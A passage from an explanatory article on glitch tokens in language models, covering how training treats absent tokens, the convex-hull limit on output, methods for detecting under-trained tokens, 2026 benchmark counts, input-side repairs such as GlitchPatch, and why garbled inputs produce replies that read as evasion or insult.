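*Glitch token catalog* concludes more broadly from such cases that frequency matters less than whether a token helps to predict what comes next. GPT-2 gains little from a stray Japanese word in an English article or a run of "ÃÂ" in a damaged page, so it learns to ignore them. A request to repeat such a token then depends entirely on something the model has learned to ignore. This fits an experiment in which ChatGPT repeated a sentence containing "龍契士" and "龍喚士" but left both out. It would also explain why ".[" is on the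 list of glitch tokens even though it occurs in almost every file. But the model might also leave out a token it had never seen, so the omissions don't show whether the tokens were missing from the training data or uninformative.

### What training does to a token that never appears

The simplest case is a token that never appears in the training text, and a very rare token comes close to it. During training, the model predicts each next token of the text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. The hidden state h is the list of numbers that the layers produce at the last position, and u(i) is the unembedding of token i. The token's score is s(i) = u(i) · h, where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up the results.

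If c is the token that actually comes next, the error, or loss, is

L = −log p(c) = log Σ exp(s(j)) − s(c).

The gradient tells the program how the loss changes when a weight changes. Differentiating L with respect to a score gives p(i) for every wrong token and p(c) − 1 for the correct one. Since s(i) changes with u(i) at the rate h, one step of training with learning rate η makes these changes:

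- the correct token: u(c) becomes u(c) + η (1 − p(c)) h
- every other token: u(i) becomes u(i) − η p(i) h

Each step therefore pulls the correct token's unembedding towards the current hidden state and pushes every other token's unembedding away in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. Suppose there are only three tokens, the hidden state is (2, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. A is the correct next token, B is correct in other contexts, and G never occurs.

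| Token | Unembedding before | Score | Probability | Unembedding after | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 51% | (1.10, 0.05) | 2.25 | 60% |
| B | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 19% | (−0.04, 0.98) | 0.91 | 16% |
| G | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.50 | 31% | (0.44, 0.47) | 1.35 | 24% |

B's probability falls a little here but will rise when B is the correct answer. G is never the correct answer, so every position in the training text lowers its probability. These reductions shrink as G's probability falls, because p(G) is a factor in each one. Practical training methods rescale the steps, but no step raises G's probability.

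The model scores all absent tokens in the same contexts, and they start with similar probabilities, so training updates them in nearly the same way. Land and Bartolo describe the result as a shared direction, away from the model's average output. Every hidden state can then include a component that gives all of these tokens very low scores.

A token's input embedding enters the calculation only when the token appears in the text, so the gradient is exactly zero for an absent token. Only weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights slightly at each step, may still change the embedding. If each step removes 0.01%, about 37% of the original value is left after 10,000 steps. Without weight decay, the embedding keeps its initial random values.

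It can be hard to tell from outside which of these happened in a given model. GPT-oss, whose weights OpenAI has published, has about 936 tokens with unusually short embeddings. In *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, fi-le attributes the short embeddings to the tokens' absence from training combined with weight decay. A commenter objected that developers normally exempt embeddings from weight decay. If the objection is right, the embeddings may have started small and stayed small.

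This account assumes that the embedding and the unembedding are separate. In a tied model such as GPT-2, the pushes on the output side also change the input embeddings. In the example, G's input embedding in a tied model would be (0.44, 0.47), even though G never appeared in the training text. Because the pushes move all absent tokens in the same direction, their lists come to share a large component, and only what remains of their random starting values distinguishes them.

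In an untied model, an absent token's embedding keeps its own random values, but the layers never learn to use them. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's first post believed that GPT-3 was untied and warned that findings from GPT-2's embeddings might not apply to it. In the commenter's view, GPT-3 goes wrong when it reads a weird token, and it avoids producing one because it learned in training that such tokens are rare. Its mechanism for copying earlier text also never had to work on these tokens.

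### Whether a token can be impossible to output

Low scores make a token unlikely, but the geometry of the unembeddings can in principle rule it out altogether. Each unembedding can be treated as a point in space. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A point lies in the hull of the others exactly when it is a weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

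Suppose that token g lies in the hull of the other tokens, so that u(g) = Σ w(j) u(j). For any hidden state h,

s(g) = u(g) · h = Σ w(j) (u(j) · h) = Σ w(j) s(j).

So the score of g is a weighted average of the other tokens' scores. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so some other token always scores at least as high as g. If g lies strictly inside the hull, some other token scores higher unless h is zero and all scores are equal, so the model would never choose g at temperature 0.

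In a simple example, three tokens have unembeddings (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0), and a fourth token, g, has their average, (1, 1). The hidden state (1, 1) points in the same direction as g and gives it a score of 2, but it gives the first two tokens 3. The hidden state (−1, −1) gives g a score of −2 and the third token 0. With these unembeddings, no hidden state can raise the probability of g above 25%. At higher temperatures, the model could still pick it by chance.

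Demeter and colleagues proved this limit in *Stolen Probability* (2020), three years before anyone wrote about glitch tokens. In an older kind of language model, they found words in the interior that received less probability than a simple count of word sequences would give them. The effect faded as they lengthened the unembeddings to 200 numbers. Grivas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about larger models in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022). *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) used Grivas and colleagues' code to check two models built on the transformer, the design that GPT models also use, and found no word that could not be the top choice.

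The proof also assumes that the score depends on the dot product alone. Some models, including GPT-J and Phi-2, add a bias, a fixed number for each token, to the score. A large positive bias can make a token inside the hull the top choice for some hidden states, and a very negative bias can keep a token outside the hull from ever being the top choice in practice. In a plot by the commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's first post, some of the rarest tokens scored low with a tiny unembedding and a strongly negative bias, while others did so with a long unembedding and a milder bias.

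### Near the centre in two models, far from it in a third

The first glitch tokens were found close to the centroid, the average of all the embeddings. A point near the middle of a cloud is probably inside its hull, so the proof may explain these tokens, though the distances that Rumbelow and Watkins published for three models make this less clear.

| Model | Average distance from centroid | Nearest token | Farthest token | Tied |
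|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 3.39 | " externalToEVA", 1.53 | "SPONSORED", 5.57 | yes |
| GPT2-xl | 1.84 | "'re", 1.10 | "rawdownload", 3.34 | yes |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | " attRot", 0.06 | a damaged character, 1.31 | no |

In GPT2-small and GPT-J, glitch tokens cluster near the centroid. In GPT2-xl, they are far from it, and the nearest tokens are among the most common in English, such as " It", " That" and " been". Control characters, which rarely appear in ordinary text, follow the same pattern as the glitch tokens in both GPT-2 models. GPT2-small has exceptions, since its twenty farthest tokens include "soDeliveryDate", "inventoryQuantity", "isSpecialOrderable" and "natureconservancy", all of which are on the lists of glitch tokens.

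GPT-J's distances match what the derivation predicts for an untied model. In the published list of its nearest tokens, they range only from 0.062 to 0.064. Vectors of 4,096 small random numbers have almost equal lengths, so embeddings left at their starting values would produce a narrow range like this, as would starting values that weight decay had shrunk at the same rate. But these distances are between embeddings, and GPT-J has separate unembeddings, so we can't use them to determine whether a token lies inside the hull that matters for output.

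The two tied models are harder to explain. In both, training pushes absent tokens along a shared direction, but their final position relative to the centroid depends on where they started and how far the ordinary tokens moved. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected different starting values and proposed checking copies of the models saved earlier in training. The derivation does help explain why their first guess, that glitch tokens had the shortest embeddings of all, was wrong. In a tied model, the output side keeps pushing absent tokens, so their embeddings don't simply stay small.

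Nearness to the centroid also explains why glitch tokens filled the lists of nearest neighbours that Rumbelow and Watkins made, not only for " newcom" but for almost any token. A reader identified this as hubness, the tendency of a few points in high-dimensional data to be near neighbours of very many others. Hubness also affects music software, and one retrieval system kept returning Joni Mitchell's "Don Juan's Reckless Daughter" for no obvious reason.

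Rumbelow and Watkins compared angles, but hubness is easier to see with straight-line distances. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, the directions from the centroid to two unrelated points are usually close to perpendicular, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the approximate distance between the points. An average token in GPT2-small is 3.39 from the centroid, so two average tokens are about √(3.39² + 3.39²) = 4.8 apart. A glitch token 1.53 from the centroid is only about √(3.39² + 1.53²) = 3.7 from an average token. The glitch token is therefore closer to nearly every token than an average token is, regardless of what the tokens mean.

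The same geometry makes it doubtful that glitch tokens near the centroid are inside the hull. A token is outside the hull of the others if it extends farther than all of them in at least one direction. If GPT2-small's tokens were spread evenly in all 768 directions, a typical token would extend about 3.39 ÷ √768 = 0.12 along any one of them, and the most extreme of 50,000 tokens would reach roughly 0.5. A glitch token 1.53 from the centroid would extend well beyond that in its own direction. Real embeddings are not spread evenly, so this estimate is rough, but being close to the centroid is clearly not enough to put a token inside the hull. The glitch tokens at the far edge of GPT2-xl are even less likely to be inside.

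A reader of the first post tried a related test on GPT2-small, using each token's own unembedding as the hidden state and checking whether that token got the highest score. The tokens that failed were very similar to the ones Rumbelow and Watkins had found. Failing this test shows that a token is hard to select, but not that it lies inside the hull, where selecting it would be impossible. For example, if two tokens have unembeddings (1, 0) and (3, 1), the first fails the test because it loses by 3 to 1 when the hidden state is (1, 0), but it wins by 1 to 0 when the hidden state is (1, −3).

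text-davinci-003 could output at least one Japanese glitch token. When a reader asked it who the father of Ares was, it answered "ゼウス" (Zeus) as a single token rather than in smaller pieces. When asked in Japanese who "ゼウス" was, ChatGPT ignored the name and introduced itself as ChatGPT.

A model can write a string even if the string's own token can never be the top choice. GPT-3 could have written "SolidGoldMagikarp" with the tokens for shorter pieces, much as it writes any unfamiliar name, or spelled it out letter by letter. It did neither, and text-davinci-003 misread the string even when it didn't have to repeat it. These failures must have begun on the input side, where the hull has no effect. The proof also doesn't predict what a model will write instead, so it can't explain an insult or an apology.

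## What counts as a glitch token, how many there are, and what repairs them

Researchers have defined problem tokens in two ways, by cause and by behaviour. An under-trained token is a vocabulary entry that seldom or never appeared in the model's training text, however well the model handles it. A glitch token is one that the model can't handle reliably, whether because it was under-trained or for some other reason. The two groups overlap, but some tokens belong to only one. Many papers nevertheless treat them as the same. Land and Bartolo, for example, describe glitch tokens as tokens that are nearly or entirely absent from training.

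Cohere's Command R model has over 1,400 emoji tokens that its developers added to the vocabulary by hand. Land and Bartolo found that the weights of these tokens look clearly untrained. However, the tokenizer never produces them because it turns the same emoji into other tokens, so a user can't trigger a failure by typing one of the emoji.

The word "hierarchy" is the opposite case. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo to spell it with hyphens between the letters and got "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y". The word is common, so a lack of training probably doesn't explain the error. The extra letters may have come from "hyphens" in the request. "Hierarchy" still counts as a glitch token for that model under their test. An offensive word that GPT-4 refused to repeat also counts as one, although the refusal suggests that the model recognized the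 word.

### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

Developers rarely publish how often each token occurred in training, so in 2024 Land and Bartolo looked for signs of this in the weights. They first set aside the tokens that a prompt can't easily test. Some contain only part of a character, because a character can take several bytes and a merge may have joined only some of them. Others are unreachable, like the emoji in Command R. Land and Bartolo found the unreachable tokens by turning each token into text, tokenizing that text and checking whether the same token came back. They also separately listed special tokens, which are markers that developers add for purposes such as showing where a document starts. Some of these are spares for later use.

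They then ranked the other tokens by how untrained they looked. In an untied model they used the length of a token's embedding, since the embedding of an absent token usually stays short. In a tied model they relied on the shared direction in which training pushes absent tokens. They took some tokens that were almost certainly unused, such as the spares or bytes that never occur in valid text, and averaged their unembeddings to get a reference r. For every token i they calculated the cosine distance

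d(i) = 1 − (u(i) · r) ÷ (|u(i)| |r|),

where the bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, treated as an arrow. The distance is 0 if the token's unembedding points in the same direction as the reference, 1 if the two are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. If r is (1, 2), a token at (2, 4) has a distance of 0 and a token at (2, −1) has a distance of 1.

A low distance or a short embedding only makes a token a candidate. For each model, Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with their repetition prompts and confirmed those whose probability never reached 1%.

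The researchers could check the ranking on OLMo v1.7 because its developers gave them the token counts. The weights tracked the counts closely, for both common and rare tokens. Running the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens confirmed 191. Testing only the most suspicious 2% had already confirmed 175 (178 in their summary table).

The prompts can give misleading results, though. The weights for the start-of-text marker in the model Jamba indicate that the marker was common in training, yet the model never gave it a probability above about one in a hundred million. Such a marker appears only in inputs, so the model probably never had to learn to produce it.

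In most models, the confirmed tokens made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The method tests only 2% of the tokens, so it can't confirm more than that. Land and Bartolo also note that some tokens they rejected still cause errors. The number of confirmed tokens varies even between models with the same vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and 800 in the larger Gemma 7B.

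Land and Bartolo could trace untrained tokens to their sources for one tokenizer, StarCoder2's, because its developers had published the text they built it from. Tokens such as "Ostschwizertütsch" came from a single file of solutions to a word game, sorted by Swiss German dialect. Land and Bartolo advise developers to build the tokenizer from text that resembles the model's training text, to clean both in the same way, and to look for untrained tokens after a small test run.

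### Three tasks instead of one

Li and colleagues defined glitch tokens by behaviour, counting a token as one if the model failed any of three tasks. For "Hello", the model had to repeat the word, spell it as "H-e-l-l-o" and state that it has five characters. They tested each token this way in seven models, which use three different tokenizers with 182,517 entries between them. For tokens without letters, they added worked examples to the request. They ran each task at temperature 0 and repeated it five times.

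They report 7,895 glitch tokens, about 4% of the entries. They attribute this number to the repetition task in one place and to all three tasks in another, so it is not entirely clear what it covers.

They also sorted the replies into types, which gives a rough idea of the rates missing from the 2023 posts. These are the shares of each type among two of the models' failed attempts to repeat a token.

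| Reply | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 53.2% | 72.4% |
| Repeating the question or asking for the string | 24.4% | 23.9% |
| Misspelling | 12.8% | 1.9% |
| Unrelated text | 9.7% | 0.8% |
| Inability or refusal | 0% | 1.0% |

Li and colleagues had no category for insults, although they quote an obscene one that text-davinci-003 produced when given a string of question marks. Nearly half of GPT-4's glitch tokens contain no letters, which helps explain the many random characters. In a typical error, the model repeats a string of brackets and quotation marks slightly wrong.

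Li and colleagues also counted how often glitch tokens appear in existing collections of chatbot conversations and instructions. In one collection, GPT-4's glitch tokens made up nearly 11 million of the 415 million tokens, or 2.6%. They take this as a sign that glitch tokens matter in practice. Some of these tokens must therefore be fairly common, and a token that is common in ordinary conversations was probably not rare in training. The behavioural test evidently catches many tokens that are merely awkward to spell, copy or count.

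The results depended on the model as well as the tokenizer. The 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 have the same vocabulary but shared only 1,070 glitch tokens, about a third of the combined total.

Running every token through a model took Li and colleagues over a week in a typical experiment, so they built a faster search called GlitchHunter. Glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings, so GlitchHunter tests clusters of neighbouring tokens and narrows the search to the clusters that contain failures. It needed 73% fewer queries, but on average it found only 63% of the glitch tokens. GlitchMiner, a later method from Wu and colleagues (2026), uses gradients to guide the search and repetition to test what it finds.

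*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, a 2026 USENIX Security conference paper by Tang and several of his GlitchPatch coauthors, turned the three tasks into a test called GlitchQuiz, which uses a wider range of wordings.

### The counts of October 2026

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues published GlitchQuiz results for every vocabulary entry of ten open models. The repetition percentages below are calculated from their counts.

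| Model | Vocabulary | Fail at least one task | Fail at repetition | Share of failing tokens that fail only at counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 17.17% | 9.1% | 24.73% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 12.38% | 7.8% | 15.05% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 13.75% | 8.3% | 17.99% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 18.42% | 9.0% | 27.20% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 11.86% | 6.8% | 19.51% |
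| Qwen3.6-27B | 248,320 | 12.50% | 7.0% | 20.86% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 248,320 | 14.20% | 7.4% | 23.02% |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 19.50% | 9.6% | 29.49% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 13.20% | 7.9% | 16.72% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 129,280 | 15.80% | 8.6% | 21.75% |

Rumbelow and Watkins's 133 "truly weird" tokens were 0.26% of the model's vocabulary. The definition of a glitch token has broadened since then, so the newer rate, which is more than fifty times higher, isn't directly comparable. In 2023 a token qualified only if the model failed to repeat it. Now it also qualifies if the model misspells it or miscounts its characters. Between 15% and 29% of the failing tokens fail only at counting, which is hard for a model because it doesn't receive text as individual letters.

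Tang and colleagues defend the counting task by noting that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes it, which they take to mean that the failures have more to do with particular tokens than with a general inability to count. That doesn't quite follow, because a model that counts short strings correctly and long ones badly would also fail on particular tokens, and they don't break down the results by length.

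Even the repetition column isn't comparable with the 133, because GlitchQuiz requires a byte-for-byte match, whereas Rumbelow and Watkins were more lenient and then narrowed their list twice. The closest equivalent from 2023 is their first pass, in which davinci-instruct-beta failed on a few thousand tokens (3,000 would be 6% of the vocabulary). We therefore can't tell from the published numbers whether the problem has grown or shrunk.

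Different definitions give very different counts for nearly the same model. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B. Tang and colleagues count 22,026 glitch tokens, about 40 times as many, in its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same number of vocabulary entries. The larger Llama model has about 6,000 fewer than the smaller one, and the larger Gemma model also has fewer than the smaller one, so a model's general ability at these tasks seems to account for part of the total.

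### Reports from recent models

Glitch tokens did not go away after OpenAI patched ChatGPT in 2023. Trying the famous strings on a new model proves very little, because a new tokenizer may split them into common pieces. Land and Bartolo found strings that caused trouble in Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, but had no effect on the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer. OpenAI changed its tokenizer for GPT-4o, and Land and Bartolo found new under-trained tokens in it, including fragments of Chinese lottery advertisements.

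The ten-model test is the strongest evidence that the problem persists, since several of its models date from 2026. But Tang and colleagues tested only open models. The DeepSeek model they tested was DeepSeek-VL2, so their result doesn't carry over to the better-known V3 and R1. For commercial models, they cite separate reports about GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, of which only the GPT-5 report gives good evidence of a glitch token.

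That report is the 2025 post by Lennart Finke, who writes under the pseudonym fi-le. According to OpenAI's documentation, the tokenizer of its open model *gpt-oss* extends the one for GPT-4o and o4-mini. Finke's post lists GPT-5 as also using this vocabulary, so he could pick suspicious tokens from the published weights of gpt-oss and try them on GPT-5. When he asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word "ауааԥсыра", it answered with a word in Malayalam, a language of southern India. Finke translates the first word as "population" and the second as "people". If he is right, the model had learned roughly what the token means but not which string it stands for.

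He also asked several models to translate Chinese tokens, mostly from gambling and adult websites, and to name the language. GPT-5 was right on all four attempts for 18 of the 49 tokens in his table, and wrong on all four for 19. Claude 4, his control, was always right, so the questions were answerable. This is good evidence that GPT-5 fails on some of these tokens, although he tested each one only four times.

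The cause is less certain. Finke had selected the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings in gpt-oss, so a search for short embeddings would have missed them. A commenter warned that the length of an embedding depends on many factors and isn't conclusive. Finke infers from the models' correct answers that they had seen some of these strings in training.

The Claude Opus 5 case probably doesn't involve a glitch token. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, Hruss (2026) reports that when the whole prompt was "see the below" followed by a long dash, the model wrote what looked like another user's message, sometimes with a complete conversation after it. Hruss first suspected a leak of other people's prompts but concluded that the model was continuing an unfinished prompt, much as a base model would. A second account, *What Claude Saw Below*, also describes the prompt as an unfinished thought.

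Readers had mixed success reproducing the effect. One got it about 70% of the time after correcting the dash. Another failed more than 30 times on Claude's website but succeeded through the API. Nobody identified an under-trained token, and changing "below" to "the math proof below" made the model write a proof. The incomplete request is enough to explain the effect.

The GPT-6 case is a user's bug report about an infinite repetition loop. A loop is weak evidence of a glitch token, because models can get stuck without any unusual input. In *Kimi K2.6 Enters Infinite Repetition Loop (Spamming "!") when thinking*, a user reports that another model sometimes repeated an exclamation mark until it reached its length limit, though the exclamation mark is among the tokens least likely to be under-trained.

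In autumn 2026 a user of the social network X said that ChatGPT "hissed" at her for three screens when she asked it to translate a sentence into Serbian. The sentence contained the Russian word "полупозвонок", the medical term for a hemivertebra, a malformed vertebra. AndroidInsider.ru tried the word on a phone and got a normal translation. The site suggests that versions of the model may differ or that OpenAI may already have fixed the fault, and it found no comment from the company. The user's account is the only evidence of the fault so far. The model also probably receives such a rare term as several tokens, and nobody has shown that any of them is under-trained.

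### Feeding the same string through other tokens

If a glitch token is the problem, the model should do better when it receives the same string as different tokens. Deleting the merge that creates the token splits the string into smaller pieces. Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B and fixed 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens, respectively, but the total number of failing tokens rose in both models. Other tokens may depend on a deleted merge. In Qwen, deleting the merge for "rastructure" also prevented the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure", which had worked before. The model then received that word in three pieces and failed the tests on it.

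GlitchPatch replaces individual glitch tokens after the tokenizer has run. When the input contains "fortawesome", the tokenizer still produces the glitch token, and GlitchPatch replaces it with ordinary tokens that spell the same letters. The tokenizer, the user's text and the model's weights don't change. With the replacement, the model describes the icon library, as it does for "fort awesome", instead of a game about building forts.

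Most strings can be split in more than one way. In the small vocabulary from the first section, "gold" could also reach the model as g·old, g·ol·d or g·o·l·d. In a real vocabulary, some strings have more than fifty alternatives. Tang and colleagues consider only splits into tokens that pass all three tasks. They estimate which of these splits are most promising from how often the individual pieces and neighbouring pairs fail, and keep the best eight. Each of the eight must then pass one repetition test, one spelling test and one counting test.

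The surviving splits go through twelve more prompts. Suppose that the original token passes P of the twelve. If a split repairs F of the failures, breaks R of the successes and adds A tokens to the input, its score is

U = F/12 − 2R/P − 0.02 A/8.

A split must score above 0.05. For example, suppose a token passes six of the twelve prompts, and a split repairs five failures, breaks one success and adds two tokens. The split scores 5/12 − 2/6 − 0.005, or about 0.08, which is just enough. If it broke two successes, its score would fall to −0.26. GlitchPatch stores the highest-scoring split as the replacement only if it also passes four new prompts. The final evaluation uses the GlitchQuiz prompts, which are worded differently from all the earlier ones.

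Across the ten models, GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens, from 80.50% in Gemma-4-E4B to 91.04% in Llama-3.1-70B. The average share of the vocabulary that fails at least one task fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. Most of this success came from choosing a split for each token. Replacing tokens by a fixed rule that undoes the last merge fixed 38% to 44% of glitch tokens in the three models where Tang and colleagues tried it. Feeding in single characters or bytes fixed at most 54%, even with no limit on the number of tokens.

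Earlier repairs work inside the model. GlitchProber, from Zhang and colleagues (2024), corrects the model's internal activity as it runs. GlitchEdit, from the USENIX paper, mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of nearby normal tokens. GlitchCleaner, from Fan and colleagues (2026), adds a small trained component that switches on when a glitch token appears. Tang and colleagues ran all of them on the same ten models.

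| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed (average) | Normal tokens broken (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | internal activity | 24.63% | 382 |
| GlitchEdit | embeddings of glitch tokens | 58.39% | 182 |
| GlitchCleaner | an added component | 70.73% | 713 |
| GlitchPatch | input tokens | 85.10% | 0 |

The zero is expected because GlitchPatch never alters a normal token. The other numbers come from the developers of the winning method, who had to adapt the competing methods themselves, so an independent comparison might rank the methods differently. GlitchPatch's replacements are specific to one version of one model, and any change to the weights or vocabulary requires a new search. The reported searches took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight graphics processors.

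### The failures that remain

Tang and colleagues report that GlitchPatch failed to repair 12.5% of the 29,451 glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. For 5.0% of the total, there was no usable alternative split, mostly because the token was a single byte or another very short unit. Another 5.6% had alternatives, but none scored above the threshold. For 1.7%, GlitchPatch stored a replacement that then failed the final test, and a few more tokens dropped out at other stages. The fix rate rose with the number of alternative splits, from 85% for tokens with one to three to 99% for those with more than fifty.

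Passing three short tests doesn't guarantee success on longer tasks. Tang and colleagues tried longer tasks on five of the models, with 2,000 glitch tokens for each model. The models had to answer a question about something with the token in its name, copy a whole sentence, or complete a piece of code that used the token as a name. Average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. Almost a third of the answers were still wrong, but Tang and colleagues report no results for normal tokens on these tasks, so it is hard to tell how many of those errors are related to glitch tokens.

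The repair hardly matters for more ordinary questions. Tang and colleagues ran four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming on all ten models, and GlitchPatch replaced a token in 489 cases. The replacement corrected five wrong answers and made two right answers wrong. The outcome didn't change in the other 482. A model can often answer a question correctly even if it can't spell or count one of the tokens in it.

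### Where the fault lies

Encoding "fortawesome" with other tokens changes neither the string nor the model's weights, so the model must already have had the knowledge about the icon library and the ability to use it. The glitch token failed because training had never properly connected it to that knowledge. For a token like this, the fault lies in its embedding and in how the layers respond to that embedding.

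GlitchEdit also suggests that the problem lies in the input embeddings. It changes only the embeddings of glitch tokens, and it fixed 58% of them. In models that use the same embeddings for input and output, the edit also changes the output side, so the result doesn't fully isolate the effect of the input.

The overall fix rate of 85% probably overstates how many failures have this cause. Smaller pieces make almost any string easier to spell and count, even one the model knows well. If "hierarchy" were split into short pieces, GPT-3.5-turbo might spell it correctly, but that wouldn't show that the original token was under-trained. Repetition is a better guide because it doesn't require knowledge of letters. When Tang and colleagues counted only the tokens that fail at repetition, the average fix rate was still 82%.

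The replacements split text in ways the tokenizer never would. Tang and colleagues cite *Broken Tokens?* by Zheng and colleagues (2025) as evidence that some models tolerate such splits and occasionally even benefit from them. But Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) report that this tolerance varies between languages, and the fixed rules that Tang and colleagues tried left more than half of the glitch tokens in their comparison broken, except for some of the splits into single characters or bytes.

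Another limitation is that GlitchPatch changes only the tokens that go into the model. The glitch token itself is as badly trained as before, so a model that can now read "fortawesome" may still be unable to output it as a single token.

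## Why the failures read as evasion, insult or prophecy

When Li and colleagues sorted two models' replies to glitch tokens, the most common failure was random characters, as one might expect from a model that misreads its input. But glitch tokens became famous for intelligible replies, such as "I can't hear you" and "You're a jerk" from davinci-instruct-beta.

The likely explanation is that the glitch token gives the later layers little or misleading information, the rest of the request remains readable, and the model continues with what people usually write at such a point. Somebody who misses a word says "I can't hear you", and the training text must contain many such exchanges, so the line is a reasonable guess at what follows a request with a missing word.

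The model clearly processed the rest of the request. Two of the replies that Rumbelow and Watkins classified as evasion, "It's a string" and "You said 'string'", repeat the word "string" from the request.

Some replies also suggest that the model was continuing a familiar kind of document. One was a scene in which "the computer" and "the user" disagree about what was said. The reply about pronunciation ended with "you say", as a line in a novel might. "You are not authorized to access this information" and "You are not allowed to post comments" are notices that websites show in place of missing content. This part of the explanation is still conjecture, because nobody outside OpenAI could look inside davinci-instruct-beta, and Rumbelow and Watkins's posts lack the obvious control, the same request with nothing between the quotation marks.

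### The "What is?" test

The best evidence that a word can go missing comes from a reader of Rumbelow and Watkins's first post, who asked ChatGPT "What is 龍喚士?" ChatGPT apologised that the question didn't contain enough information and asked for more context, which looks like evasion. When the reader told it to repeat the original question, it answered "What is?"

If ChatGPT could read only "What is?", its apology was accurate and it wasn't hiding anything. The second answer might reflect trouble writing the token rather than reading it, since these models can't repeat glitch tokens. But the Japanese question about "ゼウス" (Zeus), to which ChatGPT replied by introducing itself, suggests trouble reading. Without the name, the question becomes "Who is?", which is a normal way to ask "Who are you?" in Japanese. ChatGPT's introduction fits that shortened question and didn't require writing the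 token.

Some of the input's meaning may still affect the output. On a second attempt at the Zeus question, ChatGPT replied that Hera was the god of water and named the conversation after Poseidon. Both responses are useless as answers, but they are about Greek gods.

In other tests, ChatGPT replaced the glitch token with a word or number that fit the context. Asked to repeat "There once was a Mechdragon from New Orleans", it wrote "person" instead of "Mechdragon". A reader also put "Mechdragon" into a Sun Tzu passage about the daily cost of an army, where the Chinese original has "gold", and ChatGPT wrote "gold". Asked to repeat "2+5=ertodd", it wrote "2+5=7". It gave the same sum when the reader typed "[blank]" instead of the glitch token, and this test was about the closest anyone came to running the missing control.

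Comments on Watkins's *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024) describe similar behaviour in later models. In stories by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, " ForCanBeConverted" became "impossible" in one context and "innovate" in another. ChatGPT interpreted " davidjl" as "DALL-E", OpenAI's image generator, but as "AI" when the prompt already mentioned DALL-E. When a commenter asked how a language model might represent itself with " davidjl", ChatGPT replaced the token with "I". The commenter wondered whether glitch tokens could reveal how a model represents itself, but that question already invites the word "I".

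The reader who ran the "What is?" test also reproduced ChatGPT's substitutions and its stopping after an opening quotation mark, but got none of the insults, religious replies, security notices or ominous remarks. Most of those had come from davinci-instruct-beta, so the test explains an apology from ChatGPT but is only indirect evidence about the insults.

### The scores behind an insult and a prophecy

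Token scores provide some evidence about the insults. In late December 2023, days before OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 models, Watkins recorded the five highest-scoring next tokens at several points in davinci-instruct-beta's replies. The percentages below are shares among those five only, because OpenAI's interface didn't show the rest.

Early in 2023, the model answered one of the strings, "?????-?????-", with the same obscene insult every time. By December it repeated the string correctly in 97 of 100 runs and gave the insult in the other three. Watkins thought OpenAI had trained the model further, while a commenter suggested a change in hardware or software.

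Watkins then started the reply with a quotation mark and looked at the probabilities for the next word, which were 40% for "I", 20% for "You", 18% for "Please", 12% for "Hi" and 9% for "The". These are ordinary ways to begin a line of dialogue. Without further prompting, the model continued with "I'm sorry, I don't understand." When Watkins supplied "You" instead, it wrote "You're a jerk", the same reply that "StreamerBot" had produced in January. Since a row of question marks and the name of a Reddit bot have nothing obvious in common, the insult probably comes from the rest of the situation, in which somebody has made an odd demand and the other person is about to answer back.

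The same numbers don't support the idea that rounding errors cause the model to switch from apology to insult. The scores for "I" and "You" were 0.69 apart, which is not close to a tie, at least for this string and this version of the model.

The best-known prophecy came from " petertodd". Watkins's requests had all been polite until he added "immediately!" to the end of one. In about half of the runs, davinci-instruct-beta then spelled out "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!", letter by letter with hyphens. The other half gave a long row of n's. The same wording produced nothing remarkable with any other glitch token.

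By December, the model had no clear favourite for the last word of the sentence. After the letters "M-A-", it gave K and N 25% each, D 22% and G 20%. The scores for K and N were only 0.02 apart, and at temperature 0 the model sometimes wrote "manipulation" and sometimes a garbled phrase beginning "make bitter". To get "madness", Watkins had to choose the third-ranked letter himself. The model had produced "madness" unaided in January, so the sentence wasn't an artefact of his choices. But there is no sign that the model was producing a fixed message. The scores don't explain why all the versions are so gloomy.

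### What "triggering" assumes

In the comments on the first post, one participant suggested that training with human feedback leaves models "traumatized", and that this is why they insult people and make excuses. Watkins then admitted he was tempted to approach GPT-3's replies as a psychologist would. The tokens seemed to him to be "triggering" the model, and parts of its behaviour reminded him of evasive and aggressive people.

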